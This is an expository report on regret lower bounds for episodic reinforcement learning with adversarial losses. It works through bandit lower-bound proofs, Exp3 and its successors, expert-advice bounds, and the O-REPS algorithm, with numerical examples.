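# Regret lower bounds in episodic reinforcement learning with adversarial losses, and how they depend on the number of actions

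## The learning problem and what a regret lower bound says

Reinforcement learning is the study of learners that improve their decisions by acting in an environment and observing the results. The usual model of the environment is a Markov decision process (MDP). At each step, the learner chooses an action in its current state, suffers a loss, and moves to a new state with probabilities that depend only on the current state and action. In an episodic MDP, the learner does this for a fixed number of steps, then returns to the beginning and starts again.

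Most reinforcement learning theory assumes that losses are drawn from a fixed distribution. In an adversarial MDP, however, an adversary may choose a new loss function for every episode, while the transition probabilities stay the same. Since the adversary could assign a high loss to every action, the learner's total loss alone is a poor measure of its performance. Theorists therefore study its regret, which is its expected total loss minus that of the best fixed policy in hindsight. Some regret is unavoidable, and the amount depends on what the learner knows and observes. In most versions of the problem, it grows as the square root of the product of the number of actions and the number of episodes.

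The problem originates in *Online Markov Decision Processes* (Even-Dar, Kakade and Mansour, 2009), which studied one endless run instead of episodes, with rewards that may change after every time step. Its regret bounds do not depend on the number of states and depend only logarithmically on the number of actions, but the learner knows the dynamics and sees the whole reward function after each step. Yu, Mannor and Shimkin (2009) studied a closely related model in *Markov Decision Processes with Arbitrary Reward Processes*. Neu, György and Szepesvári introduced the layered, episodic form in 2010. They obtained regret of order √T for a learner that sees only its own losses, assuming that every policy reaches every state with some minimum probability. *Online Learning in Episodic Markovian Decision Processes by Relative Entropy Policy Search* (Zimin and Neu, 2013) removed that assumption. For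 the endless run, Neu, György and colleagues obtained regret of order √T up to a logarithmic factor in *Online Markov Decision Processes under Bandit Feedback*, assuming that every policy settles quickly into its long-run behavior.

### A process with two layers

In a layered MDP, the S states are split into H layers. Every episode starts in the single state of the first layer, each action moves the learner to some state in the next layer, and the episode ends after H steps. A actions are available in each state, and a policy π gives the probability of each action in each state. The loss at each step lies between 0 and 1, so the total loss in an episode is at most H. Assuming layers loses little generality, because any process with a fixed number of steps can be made layered by giving each state a separate copy for each step.

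In this example, H = 2, S = 3 and A = 2. The start state is s, and the second layer contains x and y. Action 1 at s leads to x with probability 0.8 and to y with probability 0.2. Action 2 leads to x with probability 0.3 and to y with probability 0.7. Over 100 episodes, the adversary uses the loss function "red" in 60 and "blue" in 40, in any order.

| State and action | Red loss | Blue loss | Total over 100 episodes | Visit probability, mixed policy | Visit probability, best fixed policy |
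|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| s, action 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| s, action 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| x, action 1 | 1 | 0 | 60 | 0.55 | 0 |
| x, action 2 | 0 | 1 | 40 | 0 | 0.8 |
| y, action 1 | 1 | 0 | 60 | 0.225 | 0.2 |
| y, action 2 | 1 | 0 | 60 | 0.225 | 0 |

The mixed policy tosses a coin at s, always takes action 1 at x, and tosses a coin at y. It reaches x with probability 0.5 · 0.8 + 0.5 · 0.3 = 0.55. Its column of visit probabilities is its occupancy measure, q(s,a). A policy's value in an episode is its expected loss from the start state, which is the sum of each visit probability times the corresponding loss. The mixed policy's value is 0.55 + 0.225 + 0.225 = 1 in a red episode and 0 in a blue one.

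Occupancy measures are useful because the value is linear in q, whereas it is nonlinear in the policy, since action probabilities multiply along a path. An occupancy measure has to satisfy only linear conditions. The entries of each layer sum to 1, and the probability of being in a state equals the probability flowing into it from the layer before. The learner can recover the policy from q as π(a|s) = q(s,a) / Σ_b q(s,b), wherever the state has positive probability. Zimin and Neu used this to turn the task into online linear optimization, in which the learner picks a point from a convex set each episode and incurs a linear loss.

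Write Vₜ(π) for the value of policy π under the losses of episode t, and πₜ for the policy the learner plays in that episode. The regret is then

Reg = E[ Σₜ Vₜ(πₜ) ] − min_π Σₜ Vₜ(π).

A learner that plays the mixed policy throughout incurs a loss of 60. The best fixed policy takes action 1 at s and action 2 at x, for a loss of 0.8 · 40 + 0.2 · 60 = 44, so the learner's regret is 16. Someone who knew the color of each episode in advance could reduce the loss to 0.2 · 60 = 12 by heading for x and taking whichever action has zero loss there. But regret compares the learner with a single policy used in all episodes, so a learner that happened to guess the pattern could have negative regret.

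The adversary is oblivious, meaning that it fixes all the losses before the first episode. It may know the learner's algorithm but not the outcomes of the learner's random choices. *Learning Adversarial Markov Decision Processes with Bandit Feedback and Unknown Transition* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2020) allows a stronger adversary that can react to earlier episodes. Lower bounds against an oblivious adversary also hold against this stronger one, because it can choose to ignore earlier episodes.

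### What the learner sees and what it knows

Suppose the learner takes action 1 at s, lands in x, and takes action 1 again. Under bandit feedback it sees the losses of those two pairs, out of six. Under full-information feedback it sees all six after the episode. In general that is H numbers against SA. (Zimin and Neu point out that work on combinatorial optimization uses the name "semi-bandit" for what MDP papers call bandit feedback. A learner that sees only the sum of the losses along its path has aggregate feedback, which is harder still.)

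Settings also differ in whether the learner knows the transition probabilities. If it knows the values 0.8 and 0.3, it can compute the visit probabilities for any policy before playing it. Otherwise, it has to estimate them as it plays, and until it has done so it cannot tell how often its own policy visits y or which occupancy measures are possible. In both cases, the benchmark is the best fixed policy under the true transitions.

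A learner can always ignore information, so a lower bound for full-information feedback also holds for bandit feedback, and an upper bound for bandit feedback also holds for full information. The same reasoning applies to known and unknown transitions. Zhang (2026), in *B²OMD*, uses this argument to settle both feedback settings when transitions are unknown. A lower bound of order H√(SAT) holds even when the learner sees every loss, and Zhang's algorithm reaches that order with only bandit feedback, up to logarithms and lower-order terms. The minimax regret is therefore essentially the same under both kinds of feedback.

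### For every algorithm, a bad instance

The minimax regret is the smallest worst-case regret that any algorithm can guarantee. Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, defines it by taking the maximum regret over models for each algorithm, then the minimum over algorithms, and notes that with an adversary the maximum is over individual sequences. In an adversarial MDP, an instance consists of both a transition function and a sequence of T loss functions.

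The order of the two operations matters because every instance has some algorithm with zero regret on it. In the example above, this is the algorithm that always takes action 1 at s and action 2 at x, whatever the losses are. No single instance can therefore give every algorithm high regret. A lower bound makes the weaker claim that for every algorithm there is an instance, possibly a different one for each algorithm, on which its regret is at least the stated amount.

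Domingues, Ménard and colleagues (2020) prove in *Episodic Reinforcement Learning in Finite MDPs* that, under mild conditions on S, A and H, and once T is at least SA, every algorithm has regret of at least H√(SAT)/118 on some MDP. The proof doesn't depend on how the algorithm works. It averages the algorithm's regret over a family of MDPs that are identical except for which single choice carries a small advantage ε. No algorithm has time to test every choice often enough to reliably find the better one, so the average regret is large, and the regret on the worst MDP in the family is at least that average.

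The ε in this proof shrinks as 1/√T. A learner would easily find a large advantage and would lose little by missing a tiny one, so the hardest value lies in between and depends on the number of episodes, T. The hard instance for a million episodes therefore has a smaller ε than the one for a thousand. Because the hard instance changes with T, the bound does not imply that regret in one fixed environment keeps growing as √T.

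Theorists drop the constant and write Ω(H√(SAT)) for the lower bound. For upper bounds they write Õ(·), which hides constants and logarithmic factors, and often they leave out terms that do not grow with T. Li and Tsuchiya (2026), in *Minimax Optimal Regret Bound for Adversarial MDPs with Unknown Transitions*, state theirs in full, which makes it a good specimen. With probability at least 1 − 11δ, the regret is at most a constant times

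H√(SAT) · log²(SAT/δ) + H²S³A² · max{SA, H²} · log(SA/δ).

The first term exceeds the lower bound by a squared logarithm and a constant, which is what "matching up to logarithms" means. The second term hardly matters once there are enough episodes, but that can require a very large number. Ignoring logarithms and constants, the two terms are equal at about 280,000 episodes for the toy example with three states, and at 10²¹ episodes for S = 100, A = 10 and H = 10. The algorithm may do much better than its guarantee in shorter runs, but the proof does not show this.

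When the learner knows the transitions and sees all losses, the regret depends on the number of actions only through a logarithm, which Õ notation hides.

### Why bounds for tamer losses carry over

Many lower-bound proofs in this area use losses that are drawn at random from a fixed distribution or never change, rather than losses chosen by an adversary. The resulting bounds also hold against an adversary.

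The adversary can use the same loss function in every episode, which reduces the problem to ordinary episodic reinforcement learning, so lower bounds for that setting also apply to adversarial losses. *Minimax Optimal Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes borrowing the ordinary lower bound in this way as common practice. Many papers on the ordinary setting use rewards, but their bounds carry over if each loss is set to 1 minus the reward. Every episode has exactly H steps, so total loss is H minus total reward, and differences between policies keep their size. In the family of MDPs that Domingues and colleagues built, all the MDPs share one reward function and differ only in their transitions. Their bound therefore holds under full information, because seeing every loss doesn't help the learner identify which MDP it is in.

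The argument needs two more steps when the losses are random. Suppose that the losses are drawn independently for each episode, and that every algorithm loses at least R more, on average, than the best policy for the mean losses. The adversary can make all the draws before the first episode, including those for state-action pairs that the learner will never visit. The learner cannot tell that the draws were made in advance, because in a layered process it visits each pair at most once per episode.

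1. The best policy in hindsight for the losses actually drawn does at least as well as the best policy for the mean losses. In symbols, E[ min_π Σₜ Vₜ(π) ] ≤ min_π E[ Σₜ Vₜ(π) ]. So the regret against the hindsight benchmark, averaged over the draws, is also at least R.
2. An average cannot exceed the maximum. So at least one particular sequence of losses gives this algorithm a regret of R or more, and an oblivious adversary may simply fix that sequence.

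*Online Learning in Unknown Markov Games* (2020) contains the same principle for whole MDPs, that the minimax regret is at least the average regret under any prior distribution over them. The argument does not construct the bad sequence, because it only needs to show that one exists. Step 1 can also add regret. If every loss is a fair coin toss, all policies have the same expected loss and R is zero, but some policy will end up with a lower total loss by chance, and the learner has regret against that policy.

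An algorithm's guarantee against every loss sequence also covers constant losses, but the converse does not hold. The argument assumes that the transitions stay fixed over time. Letting the adversary change them as well is a separate and harder problem.

### Counting episodes, steps and states

Papers on this subject use the same letters for different things, so their bounds can't be compared without converting the notation. In this report, T is the number of episodes and S is the number of states across all layers. *Is Q-learning Provably Efficient?* (Jin, Allen-Zhu and colleagues, 2018) uses T for the number of single steps, which is H times larger. It uses S for the number of states available at each step, which is H times smaller than S here when each step has its own transitions. Domingues and colleagues also use S for the number of states per step, but their T is the number of episodes.

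For example, with H = 10 steps per episode, 10 states per step (100 in all) and A = 4 actions, 10,000 episodes make 100,000 steps.

- The 2018 lower bound of Jin and colleagues is √(H²SAT) in their symbols: √(100 · 10 · 4 · 100,000) = 20,000.
- Domingues and colleagues write √(H³SAT): √(1,000 · 10 · 4 · 10,000) = 20,000.
- In the symbols used here it is H√(SAT): 10 · √(100 · 4 · 10,000) = 20,000.

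All three formulas express the same result. Using 10,000 for T in the first formula would give about 6,325, which is too small by a factor of √H.

Conversely, the formula √(HSAT) can refer to two different results. Zimin and Neu give it as a lower bound for known transitions and bandit feedback, with a constant of 0.04, where T is the number of episodes and S is the total number of states. *Minimax Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning* (Azar, Osband and Munos, 2017) has the same expression for a learner that does not know the transitions, but there T counts steps and the rewards are known and never change. The transitions are also stage-independent, meaning that one transition function applies at all H steps of the episode, and S counts each state once rather than once per step.

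Not knowing the transitions can raise the lower bound on regret, even though the two formulas agree for the sizes above. Zimin and Neu's formula gives √(10 · 100 · 4 · 10,000), and that of Azar and colleagues gives √(10 · 10 · 4 · 100,000). Both are about 6,325, because the second formula's count of states is smaller by a factor of H and its count of time is larger by the same factor. But the learner in the second case can pool its observations from all ten steps because they share one transition function. If each layer instead has its own unknown transitions, the lower bound rises by a factor of √H, to H√(SAT), or 20,000.

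## One state and one step: the adversarial bandit

When S = H = 1, the Markov decision process reduces to the adversarial bandit problem. In each episode the learner picks one of A actions, suffers its loss and doesn't see the losses of the others. It always returns to the same state, so it has no transitions to learn. The problem is named after a gambler choosing among slot machines ("one-armed bandits"). Actions are called arms, and episodes are called rounds.

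Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues (2002) proved in *The Nonstochastic Multiarmed Bandit Problem* that any algorithm suffers regret of at least (1/20) · min{√(AT), T} for every A ≥ 2 and every T. Many lower bounds for larger MDPs reuse their proof. For example, Domingues and colleagues apply the same reasoning to a tree-shaped MDP in which the learner must find the right state, action and step. This MDP behaves like one bandit with about HSA arms in their notation, where S counts the states per step. In the notation used here, that is about SA arms. Auer and colleagues work with rewards, but the version below uses losses.

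### The lower bound, step by step

In a reference instance, all arms are identical. Every loss is a fair coin toss between 0 and 1, so every algorithm has an expected loss of T/2. For each arm i, an alternative instance differs only in that arm i has loss 1 with probability ½ − ε. E₀ and Eᵢ denote expectations in the reference instance and in alternative i, and Nᵢ is the number of times the learner pulls arm i.

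In alternative i, each pull of any other arm costs ε more on average than a pull of arm i. The regret against arm i is therefore

ε · (T − Eᵢ[Nᵢ]),

and it is small only if the learner pulls arm i most of the time.

In the reference instance, the expected numbers of pulls of the A arms add up to T, so at least one arm i has E₀[Nᵢ] ≤ T/A. Because the adversary knows the algorithm, it can identify such an arm, and it plays alternative i.

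Will the learner notice? It behaves differently in alternative i only if it sees different losses, and the losses have a different distribution only when it pulls arm i. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much evidence those pulls provide. For two distributions P and Q it is

KL(P‖Q) = Σₓ P(x) · ln( P(x) / Q(x) ),

the average log-likelihood ratio when P is the true distribution. For one toss of a fair coin against one toss of the biased coin, it equals

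½ ln( ½ / (½ − ε) ) + ½ ln( ½ / (½ + ε) ) = −½ ln(1 − 4ε²) ≈ 2ε².

The square appears because a loss of 1 is evidence for the fair coin and a loss of 0 is almost equally strong evidence against it, so the terms in ε cancel in the average and only terms in ε² remain.

KL divergence also adds up over rounds. A round in which the learner pulls another arm contributes nothing, since both instances give that arm a fair coin. Over the whole run, the divergence between what the learner sees in the two instances is thus E₀[Nᵢ] times the divergence of a single pull. The expectation here is the one under the reference instance, where the pigeonhole step already limits it to T/A. For ε ≤ ¼ a single pull contributes at most 2.31ε², so

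KL(P₀‖Pᵢ) ≤ 2.31 · ε² · T/A.

Pinsker's inequality turns this divergence into a limit on behavior. For any event, the probabilities under P and Q differ by at most √(KL(P‖Q)/2). For a quantity between 0 and T, such as Nᵢ, the expectations differ by at most T times as much. Hence

Eᵢ[Nᵢ] ≤ T/A + T · √(KL(P₀‖Pᵢ)/2) ≤ T/A + 1.08 · εT · √(T/A),

and the regret is at least

εT · (1 − 1/A − 1.08 · ε√(T/A)).

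It remains to choose ε. If T is at least A, the adversary can set ε = ¼√(A/T), which makes the last term in the brackets 0.27. The regret is then at least

¼√(AT) · (0.73 − 1/A).

With two arms this bound is about 0.057√(AT), slightly above the theorem's constant of 1/20, and with many arms it approaches 0.18√(AT). The losses in this argument are random, but the bound carries over to an oblivious adversary, as other such bounds do.

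Auer and colleagues draw the good arm uniformly at random instead of looking for the neglected one. The arithmetic is the same, since the average of E₀[Nᵢ] over all arms is exactly T/A. With the random draw, a single distribution over losses is hard for all algorithms, so the adversary need not know which algorithm it faces.

### One fact behind both square roots

The average of n coin tosses typically differs from its mean by about 1/(2√n). To detect a gap of ε, the learner needs this error to be smaller than ε, which takes about 1/ε² tosses. The KL calculation gives the same number, because each pull adds 2ε² of evidence and the total becomes convincing after about 1/ε² pulls.

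Any of the A arms could be the good one, and pulling one arm gives no information about the others, so the learner needs about A/ε² pulls to find the good arm. If T is larger than that, the learner loses ε on each of those pulls, or about A/ε in total, before finding the arm. If T is smaller, the learner cannot find the arm and loses about εT. Up to constants and logarithms, its regret is the smaller of A/ε and εT. The table shows this for T = 10,000.

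| Arms | Gap ε | Pulls needed per arm | Pulls needed in all | Approximate regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 100 | 1,000 | 100 |
| 10 | 0.0316 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 316 |
| 10 | 0.01 | 10,000 | 100,000 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 0.316 | 10 | 10,000 | 3,162 |
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 100 | 100,000 | 1,000 |

The adversary does best when the learner needs all T pulls to detect the gap ε, so that A/ε² = T. This gives ε = √(A/T) and a regret of εT = √(AT). The smallest gap the learner can detect shrinks only as 1/√T, so the regret still grows as √T over longer runs. With more arms, each arm gets fewer pulls, and the gap that the adversary can hide grows as √A. If the learner saw every arm's loss in each round, the regret would depend on A only through log A.

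Seldin (2025), in *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty*, analyzes two arms with a known gap Δ. A learner that tries both arms equally often and then commits to the better one has regret of at most the smaller of ΔT and 2 ln(TΔ²)/Δ + 2/Δ. This bound grows as the gap shrinks, although each mistake adds less regret, until the gap is so small that finding the better arm is no longer worth the exploration it requires.

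For arms whose loss distributions stay fixed while T grows, algorithms with regret of order log T have existed for decades. Auer and colleagues point out that this does not contradict their lower bound, because their ε changes with T. The logarithmic bounds have the gaps between arms in the denominator, and these gaps can be arbitrarily small.

### Ten arms, a thousand arms, and more arms than rounds

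The proof uses a gap that is a quarter of the crossing point in the table. With T = 10,000 and A = 10, the gap is ε = 0.0079, so the good arm has a mean loss of 0.4921 and the others 0.5. In the reference instance, the learner pulls some arm at most 1,000 times on average. Those pulls give a KL divergence of 0.125, so by Pinsker's inequality the learner pulls that arm at most 2,500 more times on average when it is the good one. The learner therefore misses the good arm in at least 6,500 of the 10,000 rounds on average, and its expected regret is at least 51.

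With A = 1,000, the neglected arm gets at most 10 pulls on average. The adversary can now use a gap ten times as large, 0.079, because 10 pulls with this gap provide about as much evidence as 1,000 pulls with the smaller one. The learner pulls the good arm at most about 2,530 times, so its regret is at least 590. Increasing the number of arms a hundredfold therefore raises the bound by a factor of about 11.5. A factor of 10 comes from the square root of 100, and the remaining factor of about 1.15 comes from the term 1/A, which is noticeable for ten arms but negligible for a thousand.

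Now suppose A exceeds T, say A = 20,000 with the same 10,000 rounds. The formula √(AT) gives 14,142, but regret can't exceed 10,000. In this range Auer and colleagues keep ε at ¼. A few dozen pulls of each arm would easily reveal a gap of that size, but the learner has only half a pull per arm on average. The same calculation gives a regret of at least 2,000. Regret now grows in proportion to T, and adding more arms makes hardly any difference.

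The bound also rules out a milder dependence on A. Auer and colleagues note that no algorithm can guarantee regret of order T^α (ln A)^β with α below 1, whatever the value of β. If one could, its regret with as many arms as rounds would grow more slowly than T, which contradicts the lower bound.

### Exp3 and the price of seeing one loss

For the upper bound, Auer and colleagues introduced Exp3, short for "exponential-weight algorithm for exploration and exploitation". It adapts Hedge, a method for learners that see every arm's loss. Hedge pulls each arm with a probability proportional to exp(−η · its total loss so far), where the learning rate η sets how strongly it favors arms with low total loss.

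Under bandit feedback the learner doesn't know these totals, so it estimates them by importance weighting. If it pulls arm a with probability p(a) and sees loss ℓ(a), it records ℓ(a)/p(a) for that arm and 0 for all others. For example, if an arm has a loss of 0.6 and the learner pulls it with probability 0.1, the estimate is 6 with probability 0.1 and 0 otherwise. The estimate is right on average, but its high variance increases the learner's regret by a factor of √A.

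The calculation is short. For any non-negative numbers xₜ(a) that Hedge takes as losses, Seldin proves that its regret, measured in those numbers, is at most

ln A / η + (η/2) · Σₜ Σₐ pₜ(a) · xₜ(a)².

If the learner sees the true losses, the inner sum is at most 1. With importance-weighted losses, the expected value of xₜ(a)² is ℓₜ(a)²/pₜ(a). The probability cancels, the inner sum becomes Σₐ ℓₜ(a)², and this can be as large as A. The regret is then at most ln A/η + ηAT/2, and the best choice of η gives

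√(2AT ln A).

For ten arms and 10,000 rounds, this upper bound is 679, about 13 times the lower bound of 51. For a thousand arms it is 11,754, which exceeds the number of rounds and so guarantees nothing. The bound is useful only when T exceeds 2A ln A, which is about 13,800 rounds for a thousand arms.

Auer and colleagues originally proved a bound with a larger constant, 2.63√(AT ln A), for a version of Exp3 that uses rewards and mixes in some uniformly random pulls. The 2.63 is 2√(e − 1) rounded up. Seldin remarks that losses lead to tighter and simpler results than rewards in the adversarial setting. With either constant, a factor of √(ln A) separates the upper and lower bounds, and Auer and colleagues left this gap as an open problem.

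### Removing the logarithm

The gap stayed open until 2009, when Audibert and Bubeck, in *Minimax policies for adversarial and stochastic bandits*, replaced the exponential function. Their algorithm, the Implicitly Normalized Forecaster (INF), gives arm i the probability ψ(Gᵢ − C). Here Gᵢ is the arm's estimated total reward, ψ is an increasing function, and the learner recomputes the constant C every round so that the probabilities add up to 1. If ψ is an exponential plus a constant, INF is Exp3. With the power function

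ψ(x) = (1/A) · (2.5√(AT) / (−x))^1.5,

the regret is at most 15√(AT). This matches the lower bound up to a constant, so the minimax regret of the adversarial bandit is of order √(AT).

Under a power function, an arm that falls behind loses probability much more slowly than under an exponential, so the learner still samples it occasionally and divides by a larger probability when it does. The effect is easy to see in *Tsallis-INF*, a later relative of INF from *An Optimal Algorithm for Stochastic and Adversarial Bandits* (2018). It picks the distribution that minimizes estimated loss plus a penalty, based on the square roots of the probabilities, for concentrating on a few arms. The two terms in the regret bound, which for Exp3 are of order ln A/η and ηAT, become √A/η and η√A · T. Setting η = 1/√T makes both equal to √(AT). Unlike INF, Tsallis-INF also doesn't require T to be known in advance.

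The constant in Audibert and Bubeck's bound is 15, which is smaller than Exp3's √(2 ln A) only if there are more than 10⁴⁸ arms. The 2009 result settled the order of the minimax regret, but at first it gave no practical gain over Exp3. Later analyses brought the constant for algorithms of this kind below 3, which is enough to beat the Exp3 bound from about a hundred arms upward.

The log A term can also return when the adversary is adaptive, meaning that it reacts to the learner's past pulls. Bacchiocchi, Cesari and Colomboni (2026), in *An Efficient Minimax-Optimal Algorithm for Adversarial m-Set Bandits*, study regret bounds that hold with probability 1 − δ rather than on average. Earlier upper and lower bounds agree on √(AT log(1/δ)) for an oblivious adversary. When δ is small and T is large, the rate for an adaptive adversary is √(AT log(A/δ)), and their new lower bound proves that the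 extra log A is unavoidable.

Their adversary secretly marks about A/32 arms and gives each a small discount, which it withdraws once the learner has pulled that arm 4T/A times. The learner can then collect discounts in at most T/8 rounds, while a marked arm that it rarely pulls keeps its discount in all T rounds, so in hindsight that arm would have been a much better choice. To avoid this regret, the learner would have to use up the discount on every marked arm, and the need to find all of them accounts for the logarithm. An oblivious adversary can't withdraw discounts in this way because it fixes the losses before the first pull.

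### Policies as experts

A bandit learner competes with A fixed arms, while a learner in an MDP competes with all fixed policies. It is enough to count the deterministic ones, because one of them is always among the best policies in hindsight. There are A^S of these, since each picks one of A actions in each of S states. With S = 100 and A = 10, that is 10¹⁰⁰ policies. A learner that treated each one as a separate arm would have a regret bound of order √(A^S · T), or 10⁵⁰ · √T, which is too large to be useful.

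This is wasteful because many policies choose the same action in a given state, so one pull tests all of them. Bandits with expert advice capture this sharing. In every round, each of N experts recommends an arm. The learner sees the recommendations, pulls one arm, and sees its loss. Its regret is its total loss minus that of the best expert. Auer and colleagues designed Exp4, a variant of Exp3 with regret of order √(AT log N) for this problem. If the experts are the A^S policies, log N is S log A, and the bound becomes √(SAT log A). Going from one state to S states seems to multiply the regret by √S.

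The exact order for N experts became known only in November 2025. *Multiarmed Bandits With Limited Expert Advice* (Kale, 2013) had improved the upper bound to √(AT log(N/A)), and *A Tight Lower Bound for Non-stochastic Multi-armed Bandits with Expert Advice* (Chase, Ito and Mehalel, 2025) proved a lower bound of the same order for N ≥ 2A and T ≥ A ln(N/A). Seldin and Lugosi had proved the best earlier lower bound, √(AT log N / log A), and conjectured that it was tight, which the new result disproves. With N = A^S, log(N/A) = (S − 1) log A, so the factor of about √S remains.

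The proof again counts the samples needed to detect a gap. Chase and colleagues divide the experts into about A/2 batches of about 2N/A each, and give each batch its own two arms, one with loss 0 and one with loss 1. Most experts choose at random between their batch's two arms, but one special expert picks the arm with loss 0 with probability ½ + ε. Pulling either arm reveals the losses of both, so it tests all the batch's experts at once. Deciding whether a batch contains the special expert takes about log(N/A)/ε² pulls, and the learner must do this for about A/2 batches. Setting the total number of pulls equal to T gives ε of order √(A log(N/A)/T), so the regret εT is of order √(AT log(N/A)).

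This lower bound does not carry over to MDPs by treating policies as experts. The theorem guarantees that some collection of N experts is hard, and the adversary chooses their advice. Two policies that agree in a state, however, always give the same advice there, and the adversary can't change it. In the proof, by contrast, the advice is random and independent across experts. The adversary must also be adaptive, because it redraws a batch's advice each time the learner pulls one of that batch's arms. Chase and colleagues conjecture that an oblivious adversary can force the same regret.

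In some MDPs, policies are easier to compete with than the worst set of equally many experts. In one example, the start state sends the learner to one of the other S − 1 states at random, whatever it does, and only the action taken there affects the loss. The learner can run a separate copy of Tsallis-INF in each of these states. A state with n visits contributes regret of order √(An), and since the visits add up to T, the total is at most of order √(SAT). The general expert bound would give √(SAT log A), which is larger when A is large.

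The expert model fits longer episodes even less well. The learner takes H actions and sees H losses in each episode, instead of one of each, and its early actions determine the states in which it can test a policy.

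## Known transitions and bandit feedback

A learner that knows the transitions and has bandit feedback only has to learn the losses. The minimax regret is then of order √(HSAT), the same as if the learner's HT steps were split equally among S separate bandit problems.

### A separate bandit in every state

In the hard instance, the start state is alone in its layer, and the other S − 1 states form H − 1 layers of equal size. Whatever action the learner takes, it moves to a uniformly random state in the next layer, so it has nothing to plan. Every loss is 0 or 1. In each state, the loss is 1 with probability ½ − ε for one good action and with probability ½ for the other A − 1 actions. The adversary draws the good action independently for each state, so observations in one state give no information about the good action in any other.

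Each state therefore contains its own bandit problem with A arms. The learner takes HT steps in T episodes and spreads them over S states, so it visits each state about TH/S times. By the bandit lower bound, its regret in one state is of order √(A · TH/S). The regrets add up, because the best fixed policy takes the good action everywhere and a mistake in one state has no effect on where the learner goes next. The total is

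S · √(ATH/S) = √(HSAT).

With H = 10, S = 100, A = 10 and T = 1,000,000, the learner visits each state about 100,000 times. Its regret is of order √(10 · 100,000) = 1,000 per state, or 100,000 over all states. The largest possible loss is HT = 10,000,000, so the unavoidable regret is on the order of 1% of that.

The constant is smaller than 1. In this example, the 99 states after the first form nine layers of 11, and the learner visits each state an expected 90,909 times. The number of visits is random, but the bandit proof still applies because the learner can't influence that number and the proof works with expected numbers of pulls. With ε = ¼√(A/90,909) = 0.0026, the proof gives a regret of at least 150 in each state, or about 14,900 in total.

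The adversary does best by spreading visits evenly across states, because the sum of √(A · n(s)) over all states, where n(s) is the number of visits to s, is largest when all the n(s) are equal. If the process always led the learner through the same ten states, one per layer, each would get a million visits and the sum would be only 10 · √(10 · 1,000,000), or about 31,600. Quadrupling the number of states creates four times as many bandits with a quarter of the visits each, which halves the regret of each bandit and doubles the total.

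### Origin of the bound

Later papers usually credit this lower bound to Zimin and Neu. In their abstract, Zimin and Neu say only that their guarantees "cannot be significantly improved under general assumptions". The bound itself takes up one sentence in their concluding section, where they describe an MDP made of S/H chains, each with H consecutive bandit problems, on which no algorithm can have regret below 0.04√(HSAT). They give no proof but refer to a theorem of Audibert, Bubeck and Lugosi for the method. A reviewer of their paper also attributed the construction to those three.

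In *Regret in Online Combinatorial Optimization*, Audibert, Bubeck and Lugosi (2012) studied a learner that picks m out of d items in every round and sees the losses of the items it picked. One of their examples is a path of m edges through a network with d edges. They list √(mdT) as both the lower and the upper bound, up to constants. An episode in a layered process with deterministic transitions fits this description, with m = H and d = SA, so the formula becomes √(HSAT). But their lower bound is for the worst collection of allowed choices, which may not be the set of paths through an MDP with S states and A actions, so proving the same lower bound for MDPs still required constructing a hard MDP.

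Tsuchiya, Ito and Luo (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Adversarial Preferences in Tabular MDPs*, did so and wrote out the proof, noting that Zimin and Neu had mentioned the instance without proving the bound explicitly. They replaced the chains with the uniformly random transitions described above. Their theorem assumes H ≥ 3 and A ≥ 5, but a loose estimate in the September 2025 version makes the last line of the proof positive only for A > 8. Li, Tsuchiya and Yamanishi (2026), in *Data- and Variance-dependent Regret Bounds for Online Tabular MDPs*, corrected the estimate. Their version holds for H ≥ 3, A ≥ 3 and T ≥ SA/(8H), with the explicit constant (√2/16) · (½ − 1/A)². For ten actions the constant is 0.014, which gives a regret of about 1,400 in the example. This is far below 14,900 mainly because the proof replaces S − 1 by S/2 and H − 1 by H/2 to shorten the algebra.

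So Zimin and Neu stated the bound and Tsuchiya and colleagues supplied the proof. The latter needed it as a first step toward a different problem, in which the learner compares two of K options in each state and sees only which one wins. The loss depends on each option's Borda score, its probability of beating a randomly chosen opponent. With a single state and n rounds, the minimax regret of this problem is of order K^(1/3) · n^(2/3). Placing one such problem in every state and adding up gives

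S · K^(1/3) · (TH/S)^(2/3) = (H²SK)^(1/3) · T^(2/3).

With K = 10 and the other numbers as before, this is about 464,000. The construction is the same, but regret now grows as the cube root of the number of options because the problem inside each state has a different rate. Tsuchiya and colleagues have an algorithm for this feedback whose regret exceeds the lower bound by a factor of S^(1/3), up to logarithmic factors.

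### O-REPS

The instance with one bandit per state involves no planning. Letting actions affect later states makes the problem harder by at most a logarithmic factor, as shown by the regret bound for Zimin and Neu's algorithm, Online Relative Entropy Policy Search (O-REPS).

O-REPS is a form of mirror descent, a method for choosing points from a convex set when each round has its own linear loss. After each round, mirror descent moves to the point that minimizes the latest loss plus a penalty for distance from the current point. A related method, follow-the-regularized-leader, minimizes the sum of all past losses plus a fixed penalty called the regularizer. For O-REPS, the two methods produce the same sequence of points if they start from the same point and the learning rate η is constant.

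The points here are occupancy measures. In episode t the learner plays the policy belonging to qₜ and records a loss estimate

ℓ̂ₜ(s,a) = ℓₜ(s,a) / qₜ(s,a)

for each pair on its path, and 0 for all other pairs. This is the importance weighting of Exp3, with the probability of visiting a pair in place of the probability of pulling an arm. The learner then chooses

qₜ₊₁ = the q that minimizes η · Σ q(s,a) · ℓ̂ₜ(s,a) + D(q‖qₜ),

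where q ranges over all occupancy measures of the process and D(q‖qₜ) = Σ q(s,a) · ln( q(s,a)/qₜ(s,a) ) is the relative entropy.

The two-layer process with states s, x and y illustrates the update. Suppose the current policy chooses uniformly between the two actions in every state, so it visits x with probability 0.55 and the pair (x, action 1) with probability 0.275. In a red episode the learner goes to x, takes action 1 and suffers a loss of 1, so the loss estimate for that pair is 1/0.275 ≈ 3.64. With η = 0.1, the update lowers the probability of action 1 at x from 0.5 to 0.41, and the probability of action 1 at s, which tends to lead to x, from 0.5 to 0.48. The policy changes at s even though the learner has seen no loss there, because the flow conditions allow an occupancy measure to put less weight on x only if the policy goes there less often.

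The learner multiplies each qₜ(s,a) by exp(−η · ℓ̂ₜ(s,a)) and then projects the result onto the set of occupancy measures. Zimin and Neu reduce the projection to an unconstrained convex minimization with one variable per state.

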